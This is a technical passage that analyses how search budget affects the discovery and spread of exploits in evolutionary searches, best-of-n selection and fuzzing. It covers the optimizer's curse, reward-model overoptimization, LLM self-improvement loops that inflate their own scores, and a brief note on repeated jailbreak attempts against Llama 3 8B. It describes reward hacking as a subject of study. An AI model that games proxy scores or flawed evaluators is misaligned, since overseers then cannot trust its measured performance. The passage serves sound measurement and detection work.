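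If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average share of misses after n evaluations is exactly 1/(n + 1). That is 10% after 9 evaluations, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. A single task with p = 0.1 has 39% misses after 9 evaluations but only 0.003% after 99. Most misses at large budgets come from the few tasks with a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average share of misses falls as n^(−b) if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). A smaller b means more tasks with p near 0 and a slower decline.

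They also found a case without the power law. In data on repeated attempts to make language models comply with harmful requests, Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the attempts allowed. Because none of the requests were very hard to get through, its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

A smooth curve pooled from twenty tasks is a poor guide to how the exploit rate will grow on any one of them. The same problem can arise within a single task if some runs settle in regions of the search space from which they can't reach the exploit, because the average then mixes their zero rate with the rising rate of the other runs.

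### Exploits that need several steps

In an evolutionary search, candidates are altered copies of earlier candidates that scored well, so the evaluations are not independent. This matters most for exploits that need several changes, because the search may or may not keep a candidate that has only some of those changes.

Suppose that an exploit needs change A and then change B, and each has a probability of 1/1,000 per evaluation. A search that had to make both changes in one step would need a million evaluations on average. If A alone raises the score, the search can keep A and then find B, which takes about 2,000 evaluations on average. The exploit rate is then 0.5% at 100 evaluations, 26% at 1,000 and 99.95% at 10,000. Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 almost quadruples the rate, whereas under independent draws it could at most double. Later evaluations are more likely to find the exploit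 than early ones because the search is more likely to have A already.

The outcome changes a great deal if A does not raise the score. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give formulas for this in a biological model where better-scoring individuals have slightly more offspring. The table applies the formulas to a population of 1,000 in which the complete exploit has a 20% advantage and B arises in one copy in 10,000:

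| Score of a candidate with only A | Chance that one such candidate leads to the exploit |
|---|---|
| 10% higher than its parent | 18% |
| Same as its parent | 0.9% |
| 10% lower than its parent | 0.04% |

The 18% is the chance that the descendants of the candidate with A take over the population, after which B eventually arises. In the other two rows, B usually has to arise while A's descendants are few and not yet extinct. There is no sharp boundary between the top two rows, since *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* finds that an intermediate with a very small advantage behaves like a neutral one.

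Ochs and Desai also consider competition between the two-step path and an ordinary one-step improvement. As the population grows, the chance that it ends up with the two-step result falls and then rises again. In a very small population, luck matters more than score, so a slightly worse intermediate can take over. In a large one the intermediate never takes over, but there are so many copies of it that one is likely to acquire B before selection removes them, a process called *stochastic tunnelling*. With the numbers in the bottom row of the table, tunnelling becomes the main route in populations of more than about 32. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the one-step improvement. If the two-step result is the exploit and the one-step improvement is honest, the exploit would become less common between a small and a medium population, and more common between a medium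 and a large one.

Many engineering searches are stricter than Ochs and Desai's model because they discard any candidate that scores worse than its parent. If the intermediate steps score lower, the search must make all the changes at once. *Average Drift Analysis and Population Scalability* (He and Yao, 2013) simulates an extreme example with strings of ten bits. The score was highest when all ten bits were equal, but otherwise it fell as the bits became more alike. From the halfway point, a search that kept only its best string had to flip exactly the right five bits in one step, which took about 83,000 evaluations on average. A search with 17 strings, which kept its best string and filled the other places at random, needed about 2,000. If the all-equal string were an exploit, the stricter search would almost never find it within 2,000 evaluations.

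### Why population size and generations act differently

An exploit that needs many small changes favours generations over population size, and a calculation shows how strongly. Suppose that an exploit needs twenty rewarded changes in sequence. Each generation produces N copies of the best candidate so far, and each copy has a 1/1,000 chance of making the next change and no chance of making two. The search moves forward one step in a generation with probability 1 − 0.999^N. With 100,000 evaluations, the four population sizes perform as follows:

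| Population size | Generations available | Generations needed, on average | Evaluations needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,009 | 20,100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 210 | 21,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 200,000 |

The first three searches would find the exploit in almost every run, while the last could never find it because it has only ten generations. In a population of 10,000, about ten candidates make the next change in every generation, and nine of them are redundant. Increasing the population reduces the number of generations needed, but only until each generation is almost certain to produce the next change. Further increases waste evaluations.

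Researchers in the runtime theory of evolutionary algorithms have proved related results for simple benchmark problems. OneMax scores a string of bits by its number of 1s, and LeadingOnes by the number of 1s before the first 0. *A Lower Bound Analysis of Population-based Evolutionary Algorithms for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2016) shows that on both problems a population-based algorithm is strictly slower than one with a single parent and a single child once the population passes a moderate size. He and Yao prove more generally that, for algorithms that always keep their best candidate, a population cannot reduce the expected number of evaluations if a higher score always means less expected time to the optimum. This is because λ children have at most λ times one child's chance of an improvement.

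That condition often fails. He and Yao's simulations, averaged over 1,000 runs each, show how much the effect of a population depends on the *fitness landscape*, meaning how scores vary between neighbouring candidates:

| Landscape | Generations with 1 candidate | Generations with 9 | Evaluations with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths, longer one looks better at first | 491 | 997 | 8,973 |
| Steady climb | 2,536 | 315 | 2,835 |
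| Two paths, shorter one looks better at first | 507 | 2 | 18 |
| Score falls on the way to the optimum | 82,774 | 370 | 3,330 |

Both two-path problems use strings of 1,000 bits, and the top score goes to a string of all 0s or all 1s. The search starts two changes away from one and 998 changes away from the other. A search with one child per generation takes each path half of the time. A search with nine children per generation takes the path that looks better at the first step unless all nine go the other way, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

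If the nearby end is an exploit and the distant end is an honest solution, the exploit rate is 50% with one child per generation. With nine, it is 0.2% if the honest path looks better at the first step and 99.8% if the exploit's path does. The same increase in population size can therefore make finding the exploit either very unlikely or almost certain.

Selection can also make a larger population less likely to succeed at all. *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2012) studies a problem called TrapZeros, where the best string is all 1s but strings starting with 00 score better than most strings starting with 11. A string starting with 11 overtakes them only once it has a long unbroken row of 1s. A single random candidate starts with 11 a quarter of the time, and it can then build that row without competition. With ten random candidates,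 there is a 94% chance that at least one starts with 00, and with a hundred it is almost certain. The 00 candidates outscore the others and fill the population before any of the 11 candidates can build its row.

Chen and colleagues prove that a small population has a non-negligible probability of finding the optimum, the all-1s string, in reasonable time, so enough separate small runs would find it. A sufficiently large population has almost no chance of doing so in that time. If the all-1s string were an exploit, the exploit rate would drop as population size grew. If it were the honest solution and the 00 strings were exploits, the larger population would almost always return an exploit.

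Lengler and Zou (2021), in *Exponential slowdown for larger populations*, give an even more surprising case, because changing any 0 to a 1 raises the score. An algorithm with one parent solves such problems in time only slightly more than proportional to the length of the string, but on some of them, increasing the population to a larger constant makes the time exponential. At any time in these problems, one group of bits counts far more than the rest. When a candidate improves in that group, its descendants outscore the rest of the population even if they pick up harmful changes elsewhere. The next improvement often occurs in one of these damaged descendants, and the damage becomes permanent. Lengler and Zou call their functions rather artificial and say most theoretical and practical studies have found larger populations helpful or neutral.

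The runtime theorems concern the time a search takes to reach the highest-scoring candidate. They apply directly to an exploit only if no honest candidate scores higher. A search can find a lower-scoring exploit much sooner, for example on its way to a better solution.

### How a discovered exploit spreads

Takeover can turn one copy of an exploit into thousands without any new discovery. If a share f of the population uses an exploit that outscores everything else, a tournament of two selects a candidate without the exploit only when both candidates lack it, which has probability (1 − f)². The exploit's share in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − f)², apart from chance and mutation.

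If one candidate in a population of 1,000 has an exploit, the exploit's share of the population is 6% after six generations, 40% after nine and 98% after twelve. A researcher who looked at ten random candidates per generation would probably not see the exploit for the first five or six generations, but would find it in almost every candidate by the twelfth. Only the ranking of scores matters in a tournament, so an exploit that scores 1% higher than the best honest candidate spreads as fast as one that scores a hundred times higher.

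Under the selection in Ochs and Desai's model, the size of an exploit's advantage affects how quickly it spreads. An exploit with a 10% advantage gains about 10% on its competitors in each generation. In a population of 1,000, it would need roughly 69 generations to reach half of the population and 115 to reach 99%. More severe exploits would therefore spread faster, at least if severity is measured by the proxy score.

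A single copy of an exploit can also disappear by chance. In the tournament example, the exploit enters two tournaments per generation on average. Even so, it has a 14% chance of entering none in the first generation and about a 20% chance of eventually dying out. In Ochs and Desai's model, a single copy with a 10% advantage dies out about 82% of the time. A longer run may discover the same exploit again, which gives it another chance to spread. The share of runs with an exploit in the final output can therefore keep rising after nearly every run has discovered one.

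Mutation can stop an exploit from spreading. In the tournament example, a rare exploit doubles each generation if every copy works. If mutation breaks more than half of the copies, each working exploit leaves fewer than one working copy on average, and the exploit dies out even though it has the highest score. Such mutation would favour exploits that survive small changes, such as being tall in Sims's simulation, over those that depend on many exact details. An algorithm that carries its best candidate forward unchanged avoids the problem.

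Selection copies exploits, so the number of exploits per evaluation no longer measures how often they are discovered. Consider a run with 1,000 candidates and 100 generations that discovers an exploit in generation 50. The exploit fills the population by about generation 63, and if nearly all copies work, around 37% of the run's evaluations use it. If the run continued to 1,000 generations, this share would rise to about 94%, even though the exploit was discovered only once.

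The sum S(n) is also no longer accurate, because each takeover changes the probabilities of the remaining exploits. Exploits that are a small change away from the dominant one become much easier to find, while those that would have started from one of the vanished honest candidates become harder to find, as in TrapZeros. A search could therefore find several variants of one exploit quickly and miss an unrelated one that a fresh run would find in its first generation.

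### Predictions that do not depend on the landscape

A few predictions hold for any fitness landscape. As the same runs continue, neither the number of distinct exploits found nor the share of runs that have found one can fall. If a single run finds an exploit with probability D, then k independent runs find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − D)^k.

Discovery is also eventually certain if every candidate has at least some probability ε of mutating directly into an exploit. Each evaluation then misses with probability at most 1 − ε, regardless of how selection works, so after n evaluations the exploit rate is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. A mutation rule that flips each of 100 bits with probability 1/100 satisfies this condition, since it can turn any string into any other. However, in the worst case ε is 1 in 10^200, so the guarantee is useless for predicting a real run.

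The landscape and the selection method determine almost everything else, including how steeply the exploit rate rises, whether a larger population raises or lowers it at a fixed number of evaluations, and whether an exploit spreads after its discovery. Longer runs are nearly guaranteed to find more exploits, so the steepness of the rise is more informative than the rise itself. Suppose 10% of runs have found an exploit after 1,000 evaluations. If every evaluation were an independent draw with the same probability p of finding an exploit, about 65% of runs would have found one after 10,000. A rate well above 65% would suggest that the search keeps partial exploits and builds on them, while a rate well below it would suggest that some runs, or some tasks in the pool, are much harder to exploit than others.

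## Why measured severity grows with search even without a bug

A longer search can widen the gap between proxy score and true score without finding an exploit, because the winner among more candidates tends to owe more of its proxy score to luck. A researcher who measures severity by this gap needs to know how much of it would appear without an exploit.

### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this problem for analysts who estimate the values of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the recommended option's estimate is too high on average.

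*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example in which three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high. With ten options, the highest is 1.54 too high on average.

The winner is the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The estimate for the truly best option equals that option's true value on average, and no option has a higher true value. So on average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the winner's true value.

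The effect is smaller when the options differ in value, because luck is less likely to decide the ranking. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to a simulation error. The effect is also smaller when the estimates share errors, as those of closely related candidates might.

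### The gap in a search with no bug

Suppose each candidate has a true quality T and an error E, and its proxy score is T + E. T and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The search draws n candidates at random and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

Let m(n) be the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's proxy score averages √2 × m(n). T and E vary equally, so the winner's true quality and its gap each average half of that, which is m(n)/√2, or about 0.71 × m(n). With 100 candidates, m(n) is 2.51 and both average about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, m(n) is 3.85 and both average about 2.7.

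The gap has grown by half, but this model contains no exploit, and the larger search returns a better candidate. So a growing gap alone is not evidence of an exploit or of harm. The same is true of the gap between visible and hidden tests that Zhao and colleagues measured.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of a high score that reflects true quality as Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)), where T is true quality and E is the error. If the error's variance were nine times that of true quality, only a tenth of a high score would be real. The curves that researchers now use to describe this problem come from the same paper. Its experiments used a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict which texts people prefer, as the proxy, and a fixed reward model in place of people's true preferences. As optimisation against the proxy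 increased, the true score first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise cannot cause the fall, because under the formula a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or some other effect was involved.

### Three kinds of error

The distribution of the errors determines what happens to the true score as n grows. The table compares three cases, with T distributed as before:

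- **Normal error.** This is the example above.
- **Heavy-tailed error.** The error also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but its density is (2/π) / (1 + x²)², so extreme values are far more common. An error above 10 occurs about once in 4,800 candidates, compared with about once in 10²³ for the normal error.
- **Normal error plus a bug.** One candidate in 1,000 uses a flaw that gives it a proxy score of exactly 10, and its true quality is 0, the same as an average candidate's.

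| Candidates (n) | Normal: true score | Normal: gap | Heavy-tailed: true score | Heavy-tailed: gap | Bug: true score | Bug: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

These are averages over many runs, and the winner's proxy score is its true score plus its gap. The three cases are nearly the same at 10 candidates, but at 1,000 the winner's true score is about three times as high in the normal case as in the other two.

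With normal error, the winner's true score keeps rising as the search grows, and each tenfold increase in candidates adds less to the gap between its measured and true scores. With heavy-tailed error, the winner of a large search is usually the candidate with the largest error, and its quality is close to average. The gap roughly doubles with each tenfold increase and has no ceiling. The bug also pulls the winner's true score down to average, but the gap stops at 10 because the flaw adds at most 10 to a score. If errors could never exceed 1, neither could the gap.

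*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches similar conclusions about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The paper finds only a very weak version of the law when errors are normal. When errors follow a power law, the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal. In the heavy-tailed case above, expected true quality is highest at a proxy score of about 3 and falls as the score rises further.

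Light-tailed errors do not always prevent over-optimisation if their size depends on true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that independent, light-tailed errors do prevent it, but also gives a counterexample without independence. In that example, true quality is normal with a variance of 1. The proxy is exact for candidates whose quality is above 1 or below −1, and the others have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but only mediocre candidates can have a very large positive error. As the required proxy score rises, the average quality of the candidates that reach it falls back to 0. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses an example in which worse candidates tend to have larger errors, and true quality falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so the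 heaviness of the tail is not a reliable guide in such cases.

### Telling a bug from noise

A bug is easier to recognise in individual runs than in averages. At 1,000 candidates, the average gap of 7.2 in the bug column is not typical of any run. About 37% of runs have not found the flaw and have a gap of around 2.3, while the other 63% have a gap of exactly 10. Researchers can see the difference by logging the best candidate over time. When a run finds the flaw, the gap jumps to 10 in a single evaluation, and the true score usually drops at the same moment. With normal error, the gap changes in small steps, and the true score drops only slightly when a luckier candidate takes the lead.

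A sudden, large jump in the best score can come from either a bug or heavy-tailed error. The sizes of the jumps may help tell them apart, since runs that find the same bug jump by similar amounts, while heavy-tailed errors produce jumps of widely varying sizes. The distinction may be partly one of naming, because a scoring program with many flaws of different sizes would look like heavy-tailed error. In either case, someone has to inspect the winning candidates to find out why they scored so well.

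Small bugs are harder to detect. If the flaw gave a proxy score of 3 instead of 10, ordinary candidates would often outscore those exploiting it in a search of 1,000, where the best ordinary candidate averages 4.6.

Scoring the winner again on new test cases helps identify luck. If the error came from the particular cases used in the search, the new score will be lower and close to the true score. A flaw in the scoring program would raise the new score as well. Wahi notes that, for automated judges, new inputs scored by the same judge can reveal memorised cases but miss a shortcut that works on all inputs. Finding such a shortcut takes a second, independently written evaluator.

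### Theory of best-of-n selection

Language model researchers have analysed the simple search used here under the name *best-of-n*. A model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score.

Wahi calculates an exact example with five possible outputs. Their true scores, in order of increasing proxy score, are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the proxy overrates the top two. The most overrated output has a proxy score of 1 and appears once in 200 draws. The winner is the drawn output with the highest proxy score. Its average true score is 0.31 with one draw, peaks at 0.68 with eight, and falls to 0.29 with 100 and 0.10 with 1,000, while its average proxy score keeps rising. Wahi also tries a proxy that overrates the most common output, which has a true score of 0 and makes up half of all draws. The winner's true score then falls from the start, so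 most of the loss from a common flaw occurs in small searches.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the average true score changes direction at most once as n grows. The theorem assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same generator, that a larger n shifts probability steadily towards higher proxy scores, and that the true score is bounded. The average true score can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Which of these happens is determined by whether the true score rises or falls with the proxy score at the bottom and top of the proxy's range.

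The theorem seems too general as stated. Suppose that the flaw in the earlier example adds 10 points to whatever score a candidate would otherwise have earned, and that candidates with the flaw vary in quality like any others. A larger search then finds several flawed candidates and picks a good one. The average true score is 1.6 at 100 candidates, 0.6 at 3,000 and 1.8 at 100,000, so it has two turning points. Limiting true quality to between −6 and 6 would satisfy the theorem's conditions without changing these figures. The proof relies on a result about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but applies it to a function that changes with n. The result does support the narrower claim that the average true score has at most one turning point if true quality, plotted against proxy score, rises and falls at most once.

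Wahi's first example satisfies the narrower condition, and so does an experiment by Khalaf and colleagues. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true score except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. The true score rose and then fell as n increased. When they reversed only the top 5%, best-of-n did noticeably worse from about 50 draws onward. A softer rule, which favored high scorers but didn't always choose the highest, did about 10% better from that point.

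### How much search a proxy can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how far one can optimise against a learned proxy before further optimisation stops helping. The answer depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K, the *divergence budget*. Each comparison records which of two responses is better. The divergence budget limits how far the distribution of selected responses may move from the generator's original distribution. For best-of-n, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 at 100 draws and 8.2 at 10,000.

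They find that the achievable improvement in the true score grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K measures the amount of search. While K is smaller than log M, more search slowly helps. After that, more search cannot raise the ceiling and may start to select for the proxy's mistakes. Raising the ceiling then requires many more comparisons. Doubling it requires log M to quadruple, so a proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons would need around 10¹².

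The normal example follows the same kind of law. The largest of n normal draws grows approximately as √(2 ln n), so true quality grows approximately as √(ln n). True quality has no ceiling because the error in this example never gets worse.

Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model as the true objective and trained smaller proxy models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws and recorded the highest true score for each proxy. A straight line in √log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy without noise in its training data, however, a line in log M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for √log M. The evidence for the square root is better for the larger proxies.

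The law concerns learned proxies, but most evolutionary searches use a handwritten fitness function, for which the closest equivalent of M is perhaps the number of test cases. The general lesson is still useful. The amount of search a scoring method can support depends on how much information it contains about the true objective, and a tenfold increase in draws adds only about 2.3 to K.

### When the search breeds from its winners

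Best-of-n draws every candidate from the same generator, but an evolutionary search does so only in its first generation. The optimizer's curse still applies within each generation, because the search picks the best of several noisy scores. The slow growth of the gap and the limits on K do not apply to the search as a whole, because each generation starts from the candidates the last one selected.

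Suppose that there is no bug and that each generation consists of ten children of one parent. Each child's true quality and error differ from its parent's by independent normal amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the best-scoring child becomes the next parent. The error persists, as it might if a program were adapting to a fixed set of tests. True quality and the gap between score and true quality each grow by about 0.11 per generation. After 100 generations, or 1,000 evaluations, both are about 10.9, compared with 2.3 for 1,000 independent draws.

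Real searches run out of easy improvements. If the changes in true quality became ten times smaller while the changes in error stayed the same size, another 100 generations would add about 15 to the gap and only 0.15 to true quality. A gap that keeps growing while the true score stays flat can therefore come from a search that has nothing left to improve and is fitting the errors of its tests.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured these effects in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Each round produces four rewrites, and the loop keeps the best if it beats the current instruction on a small set of questions. The *breeder's equation*, from animal breeding, gives the real share of a winner's measured advantage over its siblings as the variance in true quality divided by the variance in measured quality. With 16 questions,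 the real share ranged from 1% to 51%.

The loops reused the same questions in every round. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 questions that the loops had not used for selection. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In another experiment, which started from an instruction that was already good, the measured gains with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the true changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

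Hu and Tang show that noise could make the true score fall if every rewrite were slightly harmful and the loop drew new questions each round. The loop would sometimes accept a harmful rewrite that scored well by luck, so the true score would drift down even though every accepted change was measured as a gain. An early experiment seemed to show such a fall, but it did not recur in a pre-registered study that reused questions. In that study, the loops' true scores ended 0.6 points below where they started, with a standard error of 0.7, while the loops' own measured scores rose by 12.5 points.

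Reusing questions may limit the damage. A winner that was lucky on these questions keeps its inflated score, so a later candidate has to be equally lucky or much better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. Their results are consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause. A lasting exploit has the same advantage and, unlike luck in measurement, also passes its score on to its descendants.

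### Measures of severity to report together

At each budget, a study of severity should report the output's proxy score, its true score and its loss against the best honest candidate. The true score shows whether the user is better or worse off with a larger search.

The loss is needed because the true score can look good even when the output uses an exploit. In the example where the flaw adds 10 points, the output of a search of 100,000 candidates has an average true score of 1.8, the same as in a search of 100 without the flaw. A search of 100,000 without the flaw would have averaged 3.1, so the loss is 1.3.

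This calculation uses as its baseline the honest candidate that the search would have returned with sound scoring, which a control arm with a sound evaluator can supply. If the baseline were instead the candidate with the highest true quality among all 100,000, which averages 4.4, the loss would double to 2.6. Half of that loss would be due to ordinary noise, since even a search with sound scoring returns a candidate 1.3 below the best one it generated.

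The optimizer's curse can also affect the baseline. If a researcher measures the true score of many honest candidates with a noisy test and takes the highest, the baseline will be too high and every exploit will look more severe than it is. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the baseline with one set of measurements and scoring it with another. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection questions, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, on a tenth of the search's budget. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but that is still about as large as a typical gain. Measuring a small loss would therefore take a few hundred questions or many runs.

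## Fuzzing experiments that measure bugs found against machine time

Fuzzing has produced some of the largest controlled measurements of how bug discovery scales with budget. A fuzzer can run a program thousands of times a second, a crash automatically signals a bug, and the records include the runs that found nothing.

Many modern fuzzers are also evolutionary searches. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer tracks which parts of a program's code each input causes to run, and it works as a loop:

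1. Start with a *seed corpus*, a set of example inputs such as a few valid image files or a single empty file.
2. Choose an input from the corpus and change it at random.
3. Run the program on the changed input. This is one evaluation.
4. If the program crashes, report the input.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Return to step 2.

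The corpus is the population, although it grows instead of staying at a fixed size. The researcher wants bugs, but the loop selects inputs that reach new code, because an input that does not crash the program gives no sign of how close it came to a crash.

### The cost of one more bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, to measure how discoveries increase with machine time. The experiments took more than four years of processor time, over half of it on one program, the XML parser libxml2.

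| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program | Discoveries counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 | Runs that crash, code reached |
| 25 with known vulnerabilities | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 | Vulnerabilities, code reached |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours, or 90 days for libxml2 | 10 | Code reached |

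The 263 programs exclude any in which the fuzzer hit a crash or ran out of new code to reach in the first few minutes. The experiments also left out the seed corpora that came with the programs, because these were often so thorough that they left little to discover. LibFuzzer stops at its first crash, so one run can find at most one bug. The AFL runs, including the 90-day ones, provide no data on bugs.

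Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the time stamps of finished runs by the number of machines. A bug found after 64 minutes therefore counts as one that 64 machines would find after one minute. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and never duplicate work.

They state two main empirical laws. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. Finding more bugs in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed with each additional bug. If one more bug takes twice as many machines, three more take eight times as many and ten more about a thousand times as many.

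The evidence for the exponential cost is a set of straight-line fits of additional discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines:

| Discoveries | Time limit | Simulated machines | Variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in 25 programs | 1 minute | 1 to 256 | 98.6% |
| Vulnerabilities in 25 programs | 8 minutes | 1 to 32 | 97.3% |
| Crashing runs, 263 programs | 45 minutes | 1 to 8 | 98.8% |
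| Code features reached, 263 programs | 45 minutes | 1 to 8 | 99.9% |

The two vulnerability rows are not independent, because both end at 256 machine-minutes of the same runs. The fits over only eight machines are also weaker evidence for logarithmic growth than they look. If discoveries instead grew as the number of machines to the power 0.3, doubling with every tenfold increase, a straight line against the logarithm would still explain about 99% of the variation between one and eight machines. Over the 256-fold range it would explain about 95%, so the 98.6% there is better evidence for logarithmic growth.

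The AFL runs show how a fitted line can fail. For three of the six programs, the corpus grew more slowly than logarithmically. For libxml2, the amount of code reached unexpectedly began growing faster, so Böhme and Falk extended those runs to 90 days. The extended runs had two phases, each very close to a straight line, and a forecast from the first phase would have been too low.

The law that more machines find known bugs proportionally faster is true by construction, because the times for many machines were calculated by dividing the times on one machine. In six hours on one machine, LibFuzzer found crashes in 166 of the OSS-Fuzz campaigns, the last after 5 hours and 55 minutes. Dividing by 512 puts that last crash at about 42 seconds, regardless of how long 512 real machines would take. The exponential growth in machine time needed to find new bugs was measured, but in longer runs on one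 machine.

Böhme and Falk, who discovered the logarithmic growth, misread it in one example and understate an attacker's chance of finding another bug. They imagine a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 100 times as many and finds five more. They say that an attacker with twice the company's new number of machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. But doubling the machines is 15% of the way from 1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so the attacker should expect to find 15% of five bugs, or 0.75 of a bug. If bugs turn up independently, the chance of finding at least one is about 53%.

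### Why the curve is logarithmic

Böhme and Falk use a model of a fuzzer that ignores feedback to explain why the machine time needed to find more bugs grows exponentially. In the model, each bug has its own fixed chance of being found by each input. The expected number of bugs found is then the same sum that applies to exploits of unequal difficulty.

The chance of finding a single bug follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines. The measured curves for individual vulnerabilities have this shape, but their positions differ greatly. LibFuzzer found the vulnerability in the c-ares library within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, but never found the ones in harfbuzz and lcms.

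Adding up many S-shaped curves gives a straight line if their midpoints are evenly spread. In a simulation, Böhme and Falk gave each bug a probability of 2^(−X) of being found by one machine within the time limit, with X drawn evenly between 0 and 32. With 1,000 bugs, each doubling of the number of machines added about 31 bugs to the total. With only one bug, the curve was S-shaped. When they drew the probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, the total flattened out.

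The exponential growth in machine time therefore depends on how the difficulty of the bugs is distributed, and the paper infers this distribution from the same straight lines that the distribution is meant to explain. The model also omits feedback, which both fuzzers in the experiment, AFL and LibFuzzer, use.

The vulnerability counts come from 25 programs, with at most one bug per run, so the logarithmic curve describes the pooled collection and not any single program. The best evidence for logarithmic growth within a single program concerns how much code was reached, not how many bugs were found.

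### Real machines and real projects

Böhme and Falk tested the assumption of perfect sharing in a small experiment, running up to 32 fuzzers at once on separate machines and measuring how much code the group reached. Fuzzers that shared one corpus reached far more code than fuzzers that each kept their own. Without sharing, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers scaled little better than 32 fuzzers with no feedback.

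The comparison is relevant to any evolutionary search, because sharing a corpus is similar to running one large search, and keeping separate corpora is similar to running several independent ones. With the same number of evaluations, the shared search could build on partial progress from every run. The same should hold for loopholes that take several steps, if the search keeps the intermediate steps. The experiment was preliminary and did not count bugs.

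Later work gives some support to the logarithmic curve. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which code coverage also grew logarithmically. The paper's own study covers about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions in 878 projects. Many bugs turned up in the early sessions because they were in the software before fuzzing started, while code coverage kept increasing.

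These sessions are a poor test of how discovery grows with budget, because the software changes between them. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing came from recent code changes. A bug found in the thousandth session may have existed for only a day. Researchers who repeatedly edit a fitness function face the same problem when they add up the budgets of all their searches.

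### Estimating the chance of something new

When a search has found no bug, a researcher can use the species-discovery framework *STADS* to estimate how likely the next input is to reveal one. The estimate is based on the number of behaviours the fuzzer has seen exactly once. If there are f₁ of these after n inputs, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is f₁/n.

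Suppose a fuzzer has run one million inputs, which took 500 different paths through a program, and 40 of those paths were taken exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 40/1,000,000, or 1 in 25,000. This is because an input picked at random from the million has a 40 in a million chance of being the only one to take its path. Such an input would have discovered a new path if it had run last.

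*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) also gives formulas for predicting what more fuzzing would find. The estimated number of unseen paths is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. In the example, this is 40² / (2 × 20) = 40. Another million inputs should find about 25 of them, after which the chance that the next input finds a new path would be about 1 in 68,000.

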